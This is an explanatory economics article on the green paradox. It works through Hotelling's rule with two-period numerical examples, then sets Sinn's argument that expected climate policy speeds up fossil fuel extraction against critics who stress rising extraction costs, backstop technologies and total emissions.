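# The green paradox: do announced future restrictions speed up what they are meant to limit?

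## How the owner of a finite stock decides when to sell

The green paradox is the claim that expected climate policy speeds up warming by making fossil fuel owners extract sooner. It is the best-known case of a more general question: whether people do more or less of an activity after a government announces a restriction on it but before the restriction takes effect.

The lead time is the period from when people first expect a restriction, or hear it announced, until it binds. If a parliament passes a ban in 2026 that takes effect in 2036, the lead time is ten years, or longer if people expected the ban before it passed. What the owner of an oil field does in that period depends partly on what they would have done if they expected no ban. Economists have had a standard account of that choice since 1931.

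The American economist and statistician Harold Hotelling explained how the owner of a finite stock decides when to sell in a paper called "The Economics of Exhaustible Resources". The conservation movement in the United States was complaining that private firms used up minerals and forests too fast. Livernois (2009), in *On the Empirical Significance of the Hotelling Rule*, recounts Hotelling's reply that competing owners would extract at the socially best pace, provided that the interest rate matched society's discount rate and the market had no other failures, such as damage to third parties. According to Gaudet (2007), in *Natural resource economics under the rule of Hotelling*, the *Economic Journal* rejected Hotelling's paper because the mathematics was too hard, and few economists took it seriously before the 1970s.

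### A barrel in the ground as an asset

Suppose an owner has one barrel of oil that costs $20 to extract and would sell today for $60. Selling now brings in $40 after costs, which would grow to $42 in a year at 5% interest. If the owner expects a price of $65 next year, waiting would bring in $45, so it is better to leave the oil in the ground. If the owner expects $61, waiting would bring in $41, so it is better to sell now. At an expected price of $62, both choices leave the owner with $42.

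Gaudet treats oil in the ground as an asset like any other. A machine earns income for its owner through what it produces, and it loses value as it wears out. Oil underground produces nothing and, in the simplest case, does not deteriorate, so the only return from holding it is growth in the profit from selling it. An owner who can earn 5% elsewhere will hold oil only if that profit grows by at least 5%.

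Other owners can make the same calculation, and their decisions move the price. If they all expected $65 next year, they would hold back oil, which would raise today's price and lower next year's, when the withheld oil was sold. If they all expected $61, they would sell now, and today's price would fall. Owners stop shifting sales between years only when price minus extraction cost grows at the rate of interest.

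Price minus extraction cost is the scarcity rent, $40 in this example. (The literature also calls it net price, royalty, shadow price or marginal user cost.) Hotelling's rule is then that, in a competitive market, the scarcity rent of a finite resource rises at the rate of interest. With *p* for the price, *c* for the extraction cost and *r* for the interest rate:

*p*(next year) − *c* = (1 + *r*) × (*p*(now) − *c*)

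When the rent grows by 5%, the price rises by only 3.3%, from $60 to $62, because rent makes up two-thirds of the price. *The Allocation of Energy Resources* (Nordhaus, 1973) shows that scarcity can therefore be hard to notice in the price for a long time and then dominate it. In its example, rent is initially only 5% of the price and the interest rate is 10%. The price rises by 8% over the first decade, then by 19%, 41% and 76% over the next three.

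### The baseline: 100 units and two periods

In a simple example, the owner has a stock of 100 units to sell over two periods, now and later. Extraction is free, so the whole price is scarcity rent. The price in each period is 100 minus the quantity sold in that period. Interest between the periods is 50%, which is about 4% a year over a decade. "The owner" here stands for many small owners, none of whom can move the price alone.

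The owner sells 60 units now, at a price of 40, and 40 units later, at a price of 60. A unit sold now for 40 grows to 60 in the bank, which is exactly what a unit sold later brings in. Other ways of dividing the stock come apart:

| Sold now | Sold later | Price now | Price later | Later price in today's money | What an owner would rather do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 60 | 40 | 26.7 | Sell more now |
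| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 33.3 | Sell more now |
| 60 | 40 | 40 | 60 | 40 | Nothing different |
| 70 | 30 | 30 | 70 | 46.7 | Hold more back |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 66.7 | Hold more back |

An even split would not last, because an owner holding a unit for later would get 50 for it, worth only 33.3 today, while buyers are offering 50 now. Owners therefore sell more today, which lowers today's price until there is no advantage in selling early.

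Algebra rules out the splits not shown in the table. Because the two quantities add up to 100, the later price always equals the number of units sold now, *q*. An owner is indifferent between the periods when 100 − *q* = *q* / 1.5. As *q* rises, the left side falls and the right side rises, so they are equal only at *q* = 60. No owner would leave units in the ground, because extraction costs nothing and an unsold unit could have sold for about 60.

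*Why wait?* (2026), a paper on decisions over time in biology, economics and machine learning, explains that the rule fixes how fast the rent grows, while the size of the stock fixes its level. With 150 units in the ground instead of 100, owners would sell 80 now at a price of 20 and 70 later at a price of 30. The price still rises by half, but from a lower start. A higher interest rate shifts sales towards the present. With the original 100 units, owners would split sales evenly between the two periods at zero interest and sell two-thirds now at 100%.

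The baseline assumes competition. If one firm held all 100 units, it would take into account that each extra sale lowers the price of everything else it sells, and its best plan would be to sell 50 units in each period at a price of 50. Livernois gives the general result that the price starts higher and rises more slowly under monopoly than under competition. A monopolist in this example therefore depletes the stock more slowly than competing owners would.

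The argument also assumes foresight, which is harder to accept. The owners have to work out that the later price will be 60. Prices of 30 now and 45 later would also obey Hotelling's rule, since 45 is 30 plus half. But at those prices buyers would want 70 units now and 55 later, or 125 in all, and there are only 100. Nordhaus doubted that anybody does this calculation for energy over several decades. A full set of futures markets, in which traders agree today on prices for delivery in distant years, would solve the problem, but no such set exists. Without it, investors who look one step ahead can all be content for a while with a price that starts from the wrong level.

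### The backstop

In the two-period example, the stock runs out. In practice, buyers would switch to a substitute if the price rose far enough. Economists call a substitute that is available without limit at a fixed cost a backstop, and it caps the price of the fuel it replaces. The term comes from Nordhaus, who required a "backstop technology" to be able to meet demand and to have a virtually infinite resource base, but not to be cheap. His candidate was nuclear power from breeder reactors or fusion. He estimated that the fuels then worth recovering would keep cars running for perhaps seventy years, and that electric cars charged from breeder reactors could run for about 100 million years. Van der Ploeg and Withagen (2015), in *Global Warming and the Green Paradox*, think of wind and solar power instead.

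The cost of the backstop affects the price of oil today. Nordhaus considered oil that is free to extract and that buyers use at a steady rate until it runs out, then switch to the backstop. On the day of the switch, oil must cost the same as the backstop. On every earlier day, it must be worth that amount discounted back to that day, or owners would change their plans. If the backstop costs $100, the oil will last 24 years and interest is 10%, a barrel is worth about $10 today. If the stock is twice as large, the switch comes after 48 years and a barrel is worth about $1 today. Because the rent depends so strongly on a date decades away, it is bound to be hard for both owners and economists to estimate.

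The two-period baseline has no backstop. Adding one that cost more than 60 a unit would change nothing, because the price never gets that high.

### How well real prices have followed the rule

Hotelling's rule fits historical prices rather badly. Gaudet plotted the yearly change in American prices for seven metals and three fossil fuels, with most of the series starting between 1870 and 1900 and all of them ending in 2004. If extraction costs were constant and prices followed the rule, prices should have risen at a rate approaching the rate of interest. The average change did not differ significantly from zero for any of the ten resources. Prices can also rise much faster than the theory predicts. Livernois notes that between 2001 and 2007 copper rose by 26% a year in real terms and crude oil by 16%. *The Optimal Extraction of Exhaustible Resources*, a 2014 policy paper from the Minneapolis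 Fed, also acknowledges that standard models based on Hotelling cannot explain how much commodity prices swing.

Flat prices do not refute the rule by themselves, because better technology lowers the cost of extraction, and a falling cost can hide a rising rent. But most attempts to isolate the rent, which Livernois reviews, also failed to support the rule. Farrow, in 1985, used monthly accounts from an underground mine and found that the rent behaved as if the interest rate were negative. Several studies of Canadian nickel found a real but small rent, in one estimate at most 5% of the metal's value. For oil and coal, Hart and Spiro (2011), whose abstract Giberson reprints in *Hotelling Takedown*, questioned the common assumption that scarcity rent makes up much of the price. This evidence matters more than the flat prices because where the rent is small, an owner gains or loses little by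 moving a sale from one year to another, and costs, equipment and current demand will determine when they sell.

Another test is what buyers pay for reserves still in the ground. In the baseline, the whole stock is worth 100 × 40 = 4,000 today, since every unit earns 40 in today's money whenever the owner sells it. Real reserves should likewise be worth today's net price times their quantity. Miller and Upton found in 1985 that the reserves of American oil and gas companies came close to this. With newer data, they found that an extra dollar of net price added only about 50 cents to the value of a barrel in the ground. The economist Morris Adelman reported that firms in the trade used a rule of thumb that valued reserves at about half the net price. Davis and Cairns later suggested that reserves are worth less because reservoir pressure limits how fast the oil comes out, so an owner cannot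 sell everything on the best day.

The most favourable evidence for the rule comes from old-growth timber. Livernois, Thille and Zhang studied auctions in which logging firms bid for the right to cut old-growth forest in the American Pacific Northwest. These forests take centuries to grow, so they are practically irreplaceable, and the winning bid is a fair measure of the scarcity rent. The rise in bids implied an interest rate of 8.6%, which is believable. However, prices were so volatile that the test could hardly have rejected the rule.

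Oil in the ground can't be counted the way trees can. In *Optimal Exploration of an Exhaustible Resource with Stochastic Discoveries*, Ekeland, Schlenker and colleagues (2022) use this uncertainty to explain why the oil price can rise more slowly than the rate of interest. Between 1980 and 2019 the world's proven oil reserves rose from about 30 years of production to about 50, even as the world kept burning oil. In their model, owners pay to explore without knowing what they will find. The price still rises at the rate of interest on average across all possible futures, but that average includes futures in which the last unexplored ground is used up and the price jumps. As long as some ground remains unexplored, the jump has not happened, so the recorded price rises more slowly than interest. This is a reasonable defence of the rule that prices rise at the rate of interest, but it also makes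 the rule harder to disprove.

Some critics object to the theory as well as its fit to the data. Khabarov, Smirnov and Obersteiner (2023), in *A note on the logical inconsistency of the Hotelling Rule*, argue that the rule does not follow from the simple models and that economists should treat it as a separate assumption. Livernois is less critical, concluding that scarcity rent may have been the least important influence on resource prices so far and that a mine operator who has to survive volatile prices and raise capital probably gives it little thought. Yet any model in which owners look ahead and try to make the most of what they own produces some version of the rule, so economists still start from it. Kellogg (2024) does so in *End Of Oil* when he asks how producers would behave if they expected the demand for oil to fall to nearly nothing by 2100.

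## The case that expected climate policy speeds up extraction

In the two-period example, owners sell 60 units now and hold back 40 because they expect a price of 60 for each unit they sell later. If they expected a lower price, they would hold back fewer. The German economist Hans-Werner Sinn based the green paradox on this reasoning. Most climate policy aims to make people buy less coal, oil and gas, and governments usually plan to tighten it over time. Owners who anticipate the tightening expect the policy to lower future prices more than present ones, so they sell sooner, and the world burns more fuel now.

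Sinn (2009) called such a policy an "announced expropriation" in a newspaper column, *The Green Paradox*. In his model, a tax can affect owners in exactly the same way as the risk of expropriation. If an owner can earn 5% at the bank and sees a 2% chance each year that a new regime will seize the oil field, oil in the ground has to gain about 7% a year to be worth keeping. A profit tax has the same effect if it shrinks the share that the owner keeps by 2% a year. In the two-period example, either a one-in-five chance of losing the stock before the later period or a certain tax of one-fifth on later sales would raise present sales from 60 to about 65. Sinn (2015), in a journal comment also titled *The Green Paradox*, says that owners do not care whether they lose their property to a coup or to pressure from environmentalists.

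A policy that is mild today and strict later also lowers today's price a little, which on its own would make owners sell less now. Sinn (2008) argues in *Public policies against global warming* that the larger future loss can outweigh this small present one. He compares the owners to a farmer who harvests in a drizzle because a downpour is coming.

### From oil taxes to climate policy

Sinn studied how taxes change the timing of resource sales long before he applied the idea to the climate. In *Taxation, Growth, and Resource Extraction* (Sinn, 1982), which he first presented in 1979, owners compare the growth in the after-tax price of their resource with the interest they keep after tax. Another of his 1982 papers dealt with oil fields that several firms share. Each firm pumps too fast, because oil seeps towards whoever drains their part of the field first. Sinn found that a percentage sales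 tax would slow the firms down only if its rate fell over time.

Sinn and Long (1985), in *Surprise Price Shifts, Tax Changes and the Supply Behaviour of Resource Extracting Firms*, showed that a sudden rise in today's price can lead a firm to extract either more or less, depending on how fast it expects prices and taxes to change afterwards compared with the interest rate.

Peter Sinclair applied this reasoning to global warming in *High Does Nothing and Rising Is Worse* (Sinclair, 1992), a paper first circulated at Oxford in 1990 whose title states its main finding. Under simple conditions, a constant tax rate on energy takes money from fuel owners but doesn't affect when they extract. To slow extraction, a government would have to make owners expect the tax to fall. Ulph and Ulph (1994) replied in *The Optimal Time Path of a Carbon Tax* that Sinclair's case for a falling tax rested on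 implausible features of his model. In their own model, some forces push the best tax up over time and others push it down, and in their numerical results it rises at first and falls later. Sinclair (1994) still favored a falling tax in *On the Optimum Trend of Fossil Fuel Taxation*, partly because people may later learn more about the damage and find ways to cut emissions. The two sides disagreed about which path would be best for society, but both accepted that a tax's path matters as well as its level.

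In his 2008 article, Sinn extended the argument from taxes to almost all government climate policy. He also published a book for the general public that year, *Das grüne Paradoxon* (English edition 2012). He reasoned that because burning a given amount of carbon always produces the same amount of carbon dioxide, the world can slow warming only if fuel owners extract more slowly, apart from growing forests and storing the gas underground. Home insulation, lighter cars and subsidised wind turbines all reduce demand, but they help the climate only if they change what the owners do. Sinn complained that the public debate ignored this, and that the Stern Review, the British government's 2006 report on the economics of climate change, mentioned energy markets only in passing.

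### The price wedge

Sinn defined a "price wedge" to cover taxes, subsidies and bans with one rule. It is the difference between the price before the policy and the price producers would receive under it if they kept to their old extraction plan. A tax of 20 per unit creates a wedge of 20. A subsidy for heat pumps that lowers the price of gas by 3 creates a wedge of 3.

Owners then compare wedges at different dates in today's money. If the wedge grows over time when measured this way, they bring extraction forward. If it stays constant, they change nothing, and if it shrinks, they postpone. Here are some taxes per unit in the two-period example, where interest between the periods is 50%:

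| Tax now | Tax later | Later tax in today's money | Sold now | Sold later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| 0 | 20 | 13.3 | 68 | 32 |
| 10 | 20 | 13.3 | 62 | 38 |
| 10 | 15 | 10 | 60 | 40 |
| 10 | 10 | 6.7 | 58 | 42 |

Suppose the government announces a tax of 20 that applies only in the later period. If owners kept to the old plan, buyers would pay 60 later and owners would keep 40, which is worth only 26.7 today. Buyers are offering 40 now, so owners sell more now. They stop at 68 units, when the present price has dropped to 32. The remaining 32 units will sell for 68 each, of which owners keep 48, and 48 later is worth 32 today. The announcement has raised present sales by 8 units before the government collects any tax.

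A tax of 10 now and 15 later does not speed up extraction, because it rises by 50%, the same as the interest rate. Owners keep 30 on a unit sold now and 45 on a unit sold later, which is also worth 30 today, so they have no reason to shift sales between periods. Buyers still pay 40 now and 60 later, and burn as much fuel in each period as they would without the tax. The owners bear the whole cost, and the value of their stock falls from 4,000 to 3,000.

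A carbon tax set as an amount of money per unit therefore speeds up extraction if it grows faster than the interest rate, leaves it unchanged if it grows at that rate, and delays it if it grows more slowly or not at all. (Where owners fear expropriation, Sinn adds that risk to the interest rate.) This complicates a standard recommendation. Newbery (2010), in *Appendix*, a note on oil prices and carbon taxes, holds that an efficient carbon tax should at first rise at about the interest rate, which puts it at the borderline. Newbery expects such a tax to fall partly, and in extreme cases wholly, on fuel producers' profits, so that it cuts emissions by less than its size suggests, and regards how much less as the practical question.

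A tax set as a percentage of the price takes more as the price rises. In the example, a constant 25% tax takes 10 now and 15 later, which is the neutral case again. This is why Sinclair found that a high tax does nothing. If the rate instead rose from 25% to 50%, owners would sell 69 units now.

Because extraction costs money, governments can raise a percentage tax slowly without speeding up extraction. The tax also falls on the part of the price that only covers costs, and owners can put off that part of the burden by waiting. Sinn calculates that extraction does not speed up as long as the tax rate grows no faster than the interest rate times the share of costs in the price. He put average production costs in 2006 at about $10 a barrel and the oil price at about $65, so costs were roughly 15% of the price. With 5% interest, the tax rate could grow by less than 1% a year. A 20% tax could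 rise to about 25% over thirty years if the cost share stayed the same.

An expected substitute has the same effect as an expected tax. Suppose an unlimited substitute is certain to be available in the later period at a price of 48. Nobody will then pay more than 48 for fuel. A later price of 48 is worth 32 today, so owners again sell 68 units now, which lowers the present price to 32. In the later period, buyers want 52 units at a price of 48 and get 32 from the fuel owners and 20 from the substitute. The owners still sell everything because extraction is free in this example.

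The wedge here is only 12, the difference between 60 and 48, yet it brings forward as many units as a tax of 20. Under the tax, the price that owners receive later recovers from 40 to 48 because they sell more fuel early and leave less for later. The substitute prevents a similar recovery.

### Governments cannot bind their successors

The table suggests that a high initial tax that grows slowly would avoid this problem. Sinn agreed that a constant tax per unit would slow extraction, as would a percentage tax whose rate fell over time, but he doubted that any government could convince owners that either policy would last. No parliament can stop a later one from changing the tax. As the world warms, voters are likely to demand stricter measures, and future politicians will have good reason to agree. Owners who foresee this will act on the tax they expect, even if the current law sets a lower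 one. If the tax is a constant 10 but everybody expects a later government to raise it to 20, owners will sell 62 units now, as in the table.

This may be the best part of Sinn's argument because it does not depend on any particular law, but that also makes the argument hard to test. If rising public concern is enough to make owners extract faster, there is no clear date when the increase should begin, and almost any year of high extraction could count as support. Uncertainty can also reduce the incentive to hurry, because owners who think governments will keep breaking their climate promises should give less weight to an announced tax.

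### Whether wind and solar can replace fossil fuels

Sinn's result holds only if owners eventually sell their whole stock, so he assumed that the price of fuel always stays above the cost of extracting it. Österle (2012), in *Fossil Fuel Extraction and Climate Policy*, points out that the result depends particularly on a fixed stock and the absence of a backstop, a substitute that would cap the price of fuel. A cheap enough backstop could make the deposits that are most expensive to extract worthless, and their owners would leave them in the ground. Sinn accepted that the paradox can disappear in a model with a backstop, but he thought that no real substitute would set a firm ceiling on the price.

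Sinn argued that a policy would have to be extremely strong to push oil prices below extraction costs. By his figures, oil in the Persian Gulf cost $1 to $1.50 a barrel to find and extract in 2009, and even oil from Canadian tar sands cost no more than $15, while the market price was about $60. He also saw problems with the alternatives to fossil fuels. Hydrogen can't easily fuel aircraft because, even compressed to 200 times atmospheric pressure, it takes up 13 times as much space as petrol with the same energy. Growing biofuels for all the world's transport would need as much land as all of its farming. Nuclear fission had lost public support after the Fukushima accident of 2011, and nobody knew when fusion would work.

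Wind and solar power were the most serious candidates to replace fossil fuels, but Sinn objected that their output varies with the weather. In 2015 he called storing electricity extremely expensive. Germany would have needed 3,500 pumped-storage plants, which store energy by pumping water uphill, to smooth its wind and solar output in 2013. That was more than a hundred times as many as it had, even though wind and sun supplied only 3% of its final energy. Sinn expected countries to keep fossil power plants running for calm, dark periods, so that beyond a certain point more wind and solar power would increase the need for fossil fuel.

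Sinn's claim is out of date for storage over a few hours, which is enough to handle the daily swings that make up much of the problem. Batteries have become far cheaper since 2015, and power companies now use them on a large scale to carry solar electricity from midday into the evening. His claim still holds for storage between seasons, which remains expensive because the battery's cost is spread over far fewer charges. At $100 per kilowatt-hour of capacity, roughly the price of battery packs in 2025, a battery that lasts fifteen years and is charged every day costs about 2 cents for each kilowatt-hour stored, before interest and losses. If it is charged only once a year, to save summer solar electricity for winter, the cost is nearly $7.

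Cheaper storage makes wind and solar power a better backstop, which weakens Sinn's assumption that owners will sell everything. But an owner who expects a good substitute in ten years also has a stronger reason to sell before it arrives, as the example with the price of 48 shows. Cheap batteries could therefore raise emissions in the near term but reduce the total. Sinn did not think a smaller total was clearly better than postponing emissions, since people who discount the future care about when damage happens, and he saw no good reason to seal off fuel for ever at the expense of distant generations. Many people who worry about the climate would disagree with him.

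### Countries outside the agreement

Sinn's other reason for pessimism was carbon leakage, which occurs when one country's cut in fuel use leads other countries to use more. In the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, a group of mostly industrial countries promised to limit their emissions. If these countries buy less fuel, its world price falls and other countries buy more. Sinn compared the Kyoto countries to churchgoers who put money in the collection tray, only for the people behind them to take it out.

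The two-period example can show how this combines with the green paradox. Suppose half of the buyers live in countries that tax fuel at 20 now and 40 later, and half live in countries with no tax. Without any tax, each half would burn 30 units now. If owners kept selling 60 units in all, the world price would fall from 40 to 30. The taxing countries would burn 25 units and the others 35, so the other countries would burn all 5 units that the taxing countries saved.

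But the tax doubles between the periods while interest is only 50%, so the owners change their plan and sell 62 units now, and the price drops to 28. The taxing countries burn 26 units, 4 fewer than before, and the others burn 36, which is 6 more, so leakage in the present is 150%. Sinn predicted that outsiders would do this in the early years of a partial agreement, burning both the fuel that members saved and the extra fuel that worried owners brought to market.

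Leakage of 100% or more depends on the assumption that the total stock extracted is fixed. If owners responded to low prices by extracting less in total, some of the saving would be permanent. Van der Ploeg (2016), in *Potential Counterproductivity of Second-Best Climate Policies*, describes the green paradox as leakage across time instead of across borders. Both kinds of leakage are large only if fuel supply responds little to price.

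### The facts that Sinn offered

Sinn argued in 2015 that the paradox had already happened, because the rise of green movements since the 1980s had frightened resource owners into selling faster and given the world decades of cheap energy. As evidence, he noted that oil in April 2015 cost about as much, after inflation, as it had just before the price jump of May 1979, even though the world economy had grown strongly and used up a great deal of oil in between.

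Flat prices are weak evidence for this. Gaudet's long series, described above, also show no significant upward trend in the prices of seven metals, and no climate policy threatened the owners of those metals. Whatever kept metal prices flat, such as better technology and new discoveries, could have done the same for oil. The timing of oil price changes also fits the argument poorly. The price collapsed in 1986, before governments had begun to negotiate about the climate. It then rose steeply between 2001 and 2007, while the Kyoto Protocol came into force and the European Union started its market in emission permits. On Sinn's account, owners should have become more nervous in those years. The date of his comparison also matters, because the oil price had roughly halved in the ten months before April 2015.

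Sinn mentioned another possible cause, political tension in the Middle East, which gives rulers reason to sell oil and move the money abroad while they can. The evidence on this is also mixed. His 2008 article discussed a study by Bohn and Deacon, who found that oil extraction tends to be slower where political risk is high, because investors hesitate to pay for exploration and wells. They also found that frequent coups and constitutional changes tend to speed it up, which Sinn took as support for his view. But a threat that discourages investment can slow extraction even if it makes owners want to extract sooner, and an expected climate policy is the same kind of threat.

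His second fact concerns lignite, a soft brown coal. In 2015 Germany had less than 2% of the world's available lignite but accounted for 17% of world output, more than any other country. Sinn asked what could explain this except fear that the Green Party would close the mines. There are more ordinary explanations. Lignite is wet and low in energy, so it is rarely worth transporting far and power companies burn it next to the mine. How much a country mines therefore depends mainly on its own power plants and what other fuels it has. Germany built many lignite plants because it had little oil or gas, and East Germany relied on lignite especially heavily. Countries with far larger deposits often have better coal or gas to burn first. German output also fell by more than half between the late 1980s and 2015, the period in which the Greens became a party of government, so if fear of them raised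 output at all, other forces were much stronger.

Neither fact can show what owners would have done without the threat of climate policy. Sinn acknowledged in 2015 that there had been very little empirical research on the paradox. A year later van der Ploeg, who admired Sinn's work, still saw a lack of convincing evidence that the effect was large. Economists have since tried to measure the effect with statistical tests around particular policies.

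### Sinn's remedy

Owners respond to how prices change over time, and governments can easily get that price path wrong, so Sinn wanted to control quantities directly. He proposed a worldwide cap on emissions with tradable permits. In the two-period example, suppose that governments everywhere together allow buyers to burn only 50 units now. Buyers will pay 50 for each unit. Owners would like to sell more, but buyers may not burn more, so owners must keep 50 units for later, when these will also sell for 50 each. Receiving 50 later is worth 33.3 today, and competition between owners drives the price they receive now down to this level. The remaining 16.7 per unit goes to the governments that sell the permits. Extraction slows, and the consuming countries take part of the owners' profit, which is why Sinn described the system as a cartel of consumers.

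The cartel must include every consuming country, or leakage returns. Sinn calculated in 2008 that the countries with binding Kyoto limits produced only 29% of the world's carbon dioxide. The United States, China, India and Australia would have added another 45% if they had joined. He admitted that the plan had serious drawbacks. Countries that both produce and consume fuel would have reason to stay out or to undercut the others, and a world body that rationed carbon would amount to central planning, with all its faults.

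Sinn also suggested taxing the interest that fuel owners earn on their money, which would require closing tax havens. In the two-period example, a 20% tax would lower the interest they keep from 50% to 40%, and they would sell about 58 units now instead of 60. Sinn liked this tax because its effect depends on its level. It always makes waiting more attractive, whereas a carbon tax does so only if it grows slowly enough.

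A worldwide cap would prevent a rush to extract only once it was in force. Countries would need years to negotiate it, and resource owners who saw it coming could spend those years selling. Österle notes that Sinn mentioned this danger only in passing. In 2008, Sinn hoped the world would act before owners had time to react.

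## The case that expected policy leaves more fuel in the ground

Sinn assumes that owners will eventually sell their whole stock of fuel, whatever the policy. His critics reply that a lower expected price makes the deposits that cost the most to extract unprofitable. Owners may still hurry to sell the rest, but they sell less in total, which may be better for the climate.

### The weak and the strong green paradox

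Whether the climate gains depends on how much worse early emissions are than late ones. Gerlagh (2010), in *Too Much Oil*, therefore split the green paradox into two claims. A weak green paradox occurs if emissions rise in the short run because people expect stricter policy or a cheaper substitute. A strong green paradox occurs if the present value of all climate damage rises. To find that value, Gerlagh multiplies the emissions at each date by the harm that a unit emitted then will do, discounts the result to today and adds up all dates:

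*Γ* = ∫ e^(−*rt*) *θ*(*t*) *q*(*t*) d*t*

Here *q* is emissions, *θ* is the harm per unit and *r* is the interest rate. Gerlagh assumes that a unit emitted early does more harm, in today's money, than one emitted late. If total emissions are fixed, bringing emissions forward always increases damage, so a weak paradox implies a strong one. If total emissions fall, damage can increase or decrease.

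### Why the total matters

Warming depends mainly on the total amount of carbon dioxide people emit, and much less on when they emit it. In their 2015 review, Van der Ploeg and Withagen estimate that four-fifths of the carbon in the air has an expected life of 300 years, and the rest thousands of years. After emissions stop, the oceans keep absorbing carbon dioxide, which cools the air, but they also absorb less and less heat, which warms it. These effects roughly cancel, so the temperature stays near its peak for centuries. A tonne emitted in 2030 therefore adds about as much to the temperature in 2100 as a tonne emitted in 2050.

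Using estimates from 2009, Gerlagh compared the carbon in fossil fuels underground with the amount people could emit after 2010 and still have a high chance of keeping warming below 2°C. That allowance was well under 500 billion tonnes of carbon. Conventional oil contained 120 to 250 billion tonnes, gas 70 to 140, coal 500 to 1,000, and tar sands and other unconventional oil 150 to 1,000. Coal alone could use up the whole allowance. Extracting all of this fuel more slowly would only delay the overshoot, so much of it has to stay underground unless people capture and store the carbon.

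### The example when owners choose their reserves

The two-period example assumed a fixed stock of 100 units. Suppose instead that owners have to pay to develop reserves before the first period, and that the nth unit costs 0.4n to develop, so the tenth costs 4 and the hundredth costs 40. Without policy, owners develop 100 units and sell 60 now and 40 later, as before. Each unit earns 40 in today's money, which just covers the cost of developing the hundredth.

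Now suppose owners learn, before they develop anything, that later sales will be taxed at 20 per unit. If they still developed 100 units, they would sell 68 now and 32 later and earn 32 per unit in today's money. The hundredth unit costs 40 to develop, so they stop at 90, where the last unit costs 36. They sell 64 now at a price of 36, and 26 later at a price of 74. After tax they keep 54 on each later sale, which is also worth 36 today.

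Present emissions have risen by 4 units, which is a weak paradox, but total emissions have fallen by 10. There is also a strong paradox if total damage rises. If carbon stays in the air once emitted, the air contains 4 more units in the present period and 10 fewer in the later one. If damage in each period is proportional to the carbon in the air, and *w* is the weight given to later damage relative to present damage, total damage changes in proportion to 4 − 10*w*. It rises only if *w* is below 0.4.

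That would take heavy discounting. If people discount damage at the example's interest rate of 50% a decade, or about 4% a year, *w* is 0.67 and total damage falls. For *w* to be below 0.4, the discount rate would have to be above 9.6% a year. If the later period stands for all the decades to come and the carbon does the same harm in each, *w* is 2 even at 50% a decade.

The threshold of 0.4 is the slope of the cost curve. Each unit that owners leave undeveloped lowers the cost of the last unit they do develop by 0.4. Competition lowers the present price by the same amount, so buyers burn 0.4 units more now. The next table shows the effect of the later tax of 20 with other slopes. In every row, owners would develop 100 units without the tax, the last of them at a cost of 40.

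| Slope of the cost curve | Sold now | Sold later | Total | Total damage rises if *w* is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 20 | 80 | Never |
| 0.4 | 64 | 26 | 90 | Below 0.4 |
| 2 | 66.7 | 30 | 96.7 | Below 2 |
| Fixed stock | 68 | 32 | 100 | Any value |

The tax leaves a lot of fuel in the ground and brings hardly any extraction forward if extraction costs barely rise from one deposit to the next, but the result is close to Sinn's if they rise steeply. Much of the disagreement between Sinn and his critics is therefore about how steeply costs rise near the last deposits worth extracting.

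### Models with rising extraction costs

Gerlagh found the same pattern in a continuous-time model where extraction costs rise in proportion to the amount already extracted and a backstop caps the price. A cheaper backstop always speeds up early extraction but never increases total damage. If costs instead rise ever more steeply towards the end, a cheaper backstop increases damage while it can only just compete with fuel, and reduces damage once it is cheap. Gerlagh thought that costs might flatten out if coal were the last fuel in use, in which case a better backstop would reduce damage at any price.

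In *Is There Really A Green Paradox?*, van der Ploeg and Withagen (2011) compare the cost of the backstop with the cost of extracting the last drop of fuel. If the backstop costs more, owners in an untaxed market extract everything, and a slightly cheaper backstop only makes them do it sooner, which is a strong paradox. If the backstop costs less, owners abandon the most expensive deposits, and a cheaper backstop makes them abandon more. In the paper's numerical example, damage rises by a hardly noticeable amount in the first case and falls very steeply in the second. Van der Ploeg and Withagen could not prove that damage always falls steadily in the second case, but they found no exception in a wide range of simulations.

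A small subsidy for clean energy can therefore be worse than a large one. If renewables cost much more than extracting the last oil deposits, a small subsidy makes owners extract their oil sooner without leaving any more of it in the ground. Van der Ploeg and Withagen find that a small tax on renewables could then improve welfare, provided that warming is harmful enough and a carbon tax is politically impossible. A subsidy large enough to make renewables cheaper than extracting the last deposits can do much more good.

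The same pair simulated such a subsidy for a growing world economy. Van der Ploeg and Withagen, in *Growth, Renewables and the Optimal Carbon Tax*, start with 20 units of oil, which stands for all fossil fuel, and lower the cost of renewables by a fifth:

| | Oil left in the ground | Years until the switch to renewables | Present value of climate damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 10 | 42.3 | 2.19 |
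| Renewables subsidy | 12.5 | 25.3 | 1.98 |
| Optimal carbon tax | 14.9 | 22.0 | 1.73 |

Owners pump faster at first under the subsidy, so there is a weak paradox, but damage falls by about a tenth. Total welfare still falls slightly, because the subsidy distorts what households and firms do, and the resulting loss is larger than the climate benefit.

The amount brought forward may also be small. Van der Ploeg and Withagen's 2015 review describes a calculation by Thomas Michielsen, who used earlier estimates of how demand for oil and coal responds to prices. Extra early emissions cancelled less than 3% of the later saving with an expected carbon tax, and between 5% and 8% with cheaper renewables. (In the example above, they cancel 4 units out of 14, or 29%.) Coal is abundant in Michielsen's model, so its owners have little scarcity rent and little reason to sell early.

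Rising costs do not rule out a strong paradox, however. Ritter and Schopf (2013), in *Unilateral Climate Policy*, include them in a model where only some countries cap their emissions. They measure damage much as in the example, by adding the change in early emissions to a weighted change in total emissions. A tighter cap can increase total damage because it raises fuel use in other countries and changes what goods are worth now compared with later. In some cases even the total amount extracted rises, an outcome they call disastrous. A strong paradox needs more special conditions than a weak one, but in this model a partial agreement can undo the savings that rising costs would otherwise bring.

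### Why the optimal carbon tax causes no paradox

Economists usually recommend a carbon tax equal to the present and future harm from one more unit of emissions. Under Sinn's rule from the previous section, a tax speeds up extraction only if it grows faster than the interest rate, which the recommended tax never does.

Suppose that a unit of carbon emitted now does harm worth 5 in the present period and harm worth 21 from the later period onwards. At 50% interest, 21 later is worth 14 today, so the right tax now is 5 + 14 = 19. A unit emitted later does only the later harm, so the right tax then is 21. The tax grows by about 11% between the periods, far less than the 50% that would leave the timing of sales unchanged. If owners choose the size of their reserves, the tax reduces sales, and therefore emissions, from 60 units to 49 now and from 40 to 31 later.

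The tax grows more slowly than the interest rate because an owner who waits avoids the present harm of 5. Van der Ploeg and Withagen (2011) derive the same result for continuous time, where the optimal tax grows at the discount rate minus a term for the damage carbon is doing at that moment. If present damage is small compared with future damage, the tax grows almost as fast as interest, which is why Newbery could treat an efficient tax as a borderline case.

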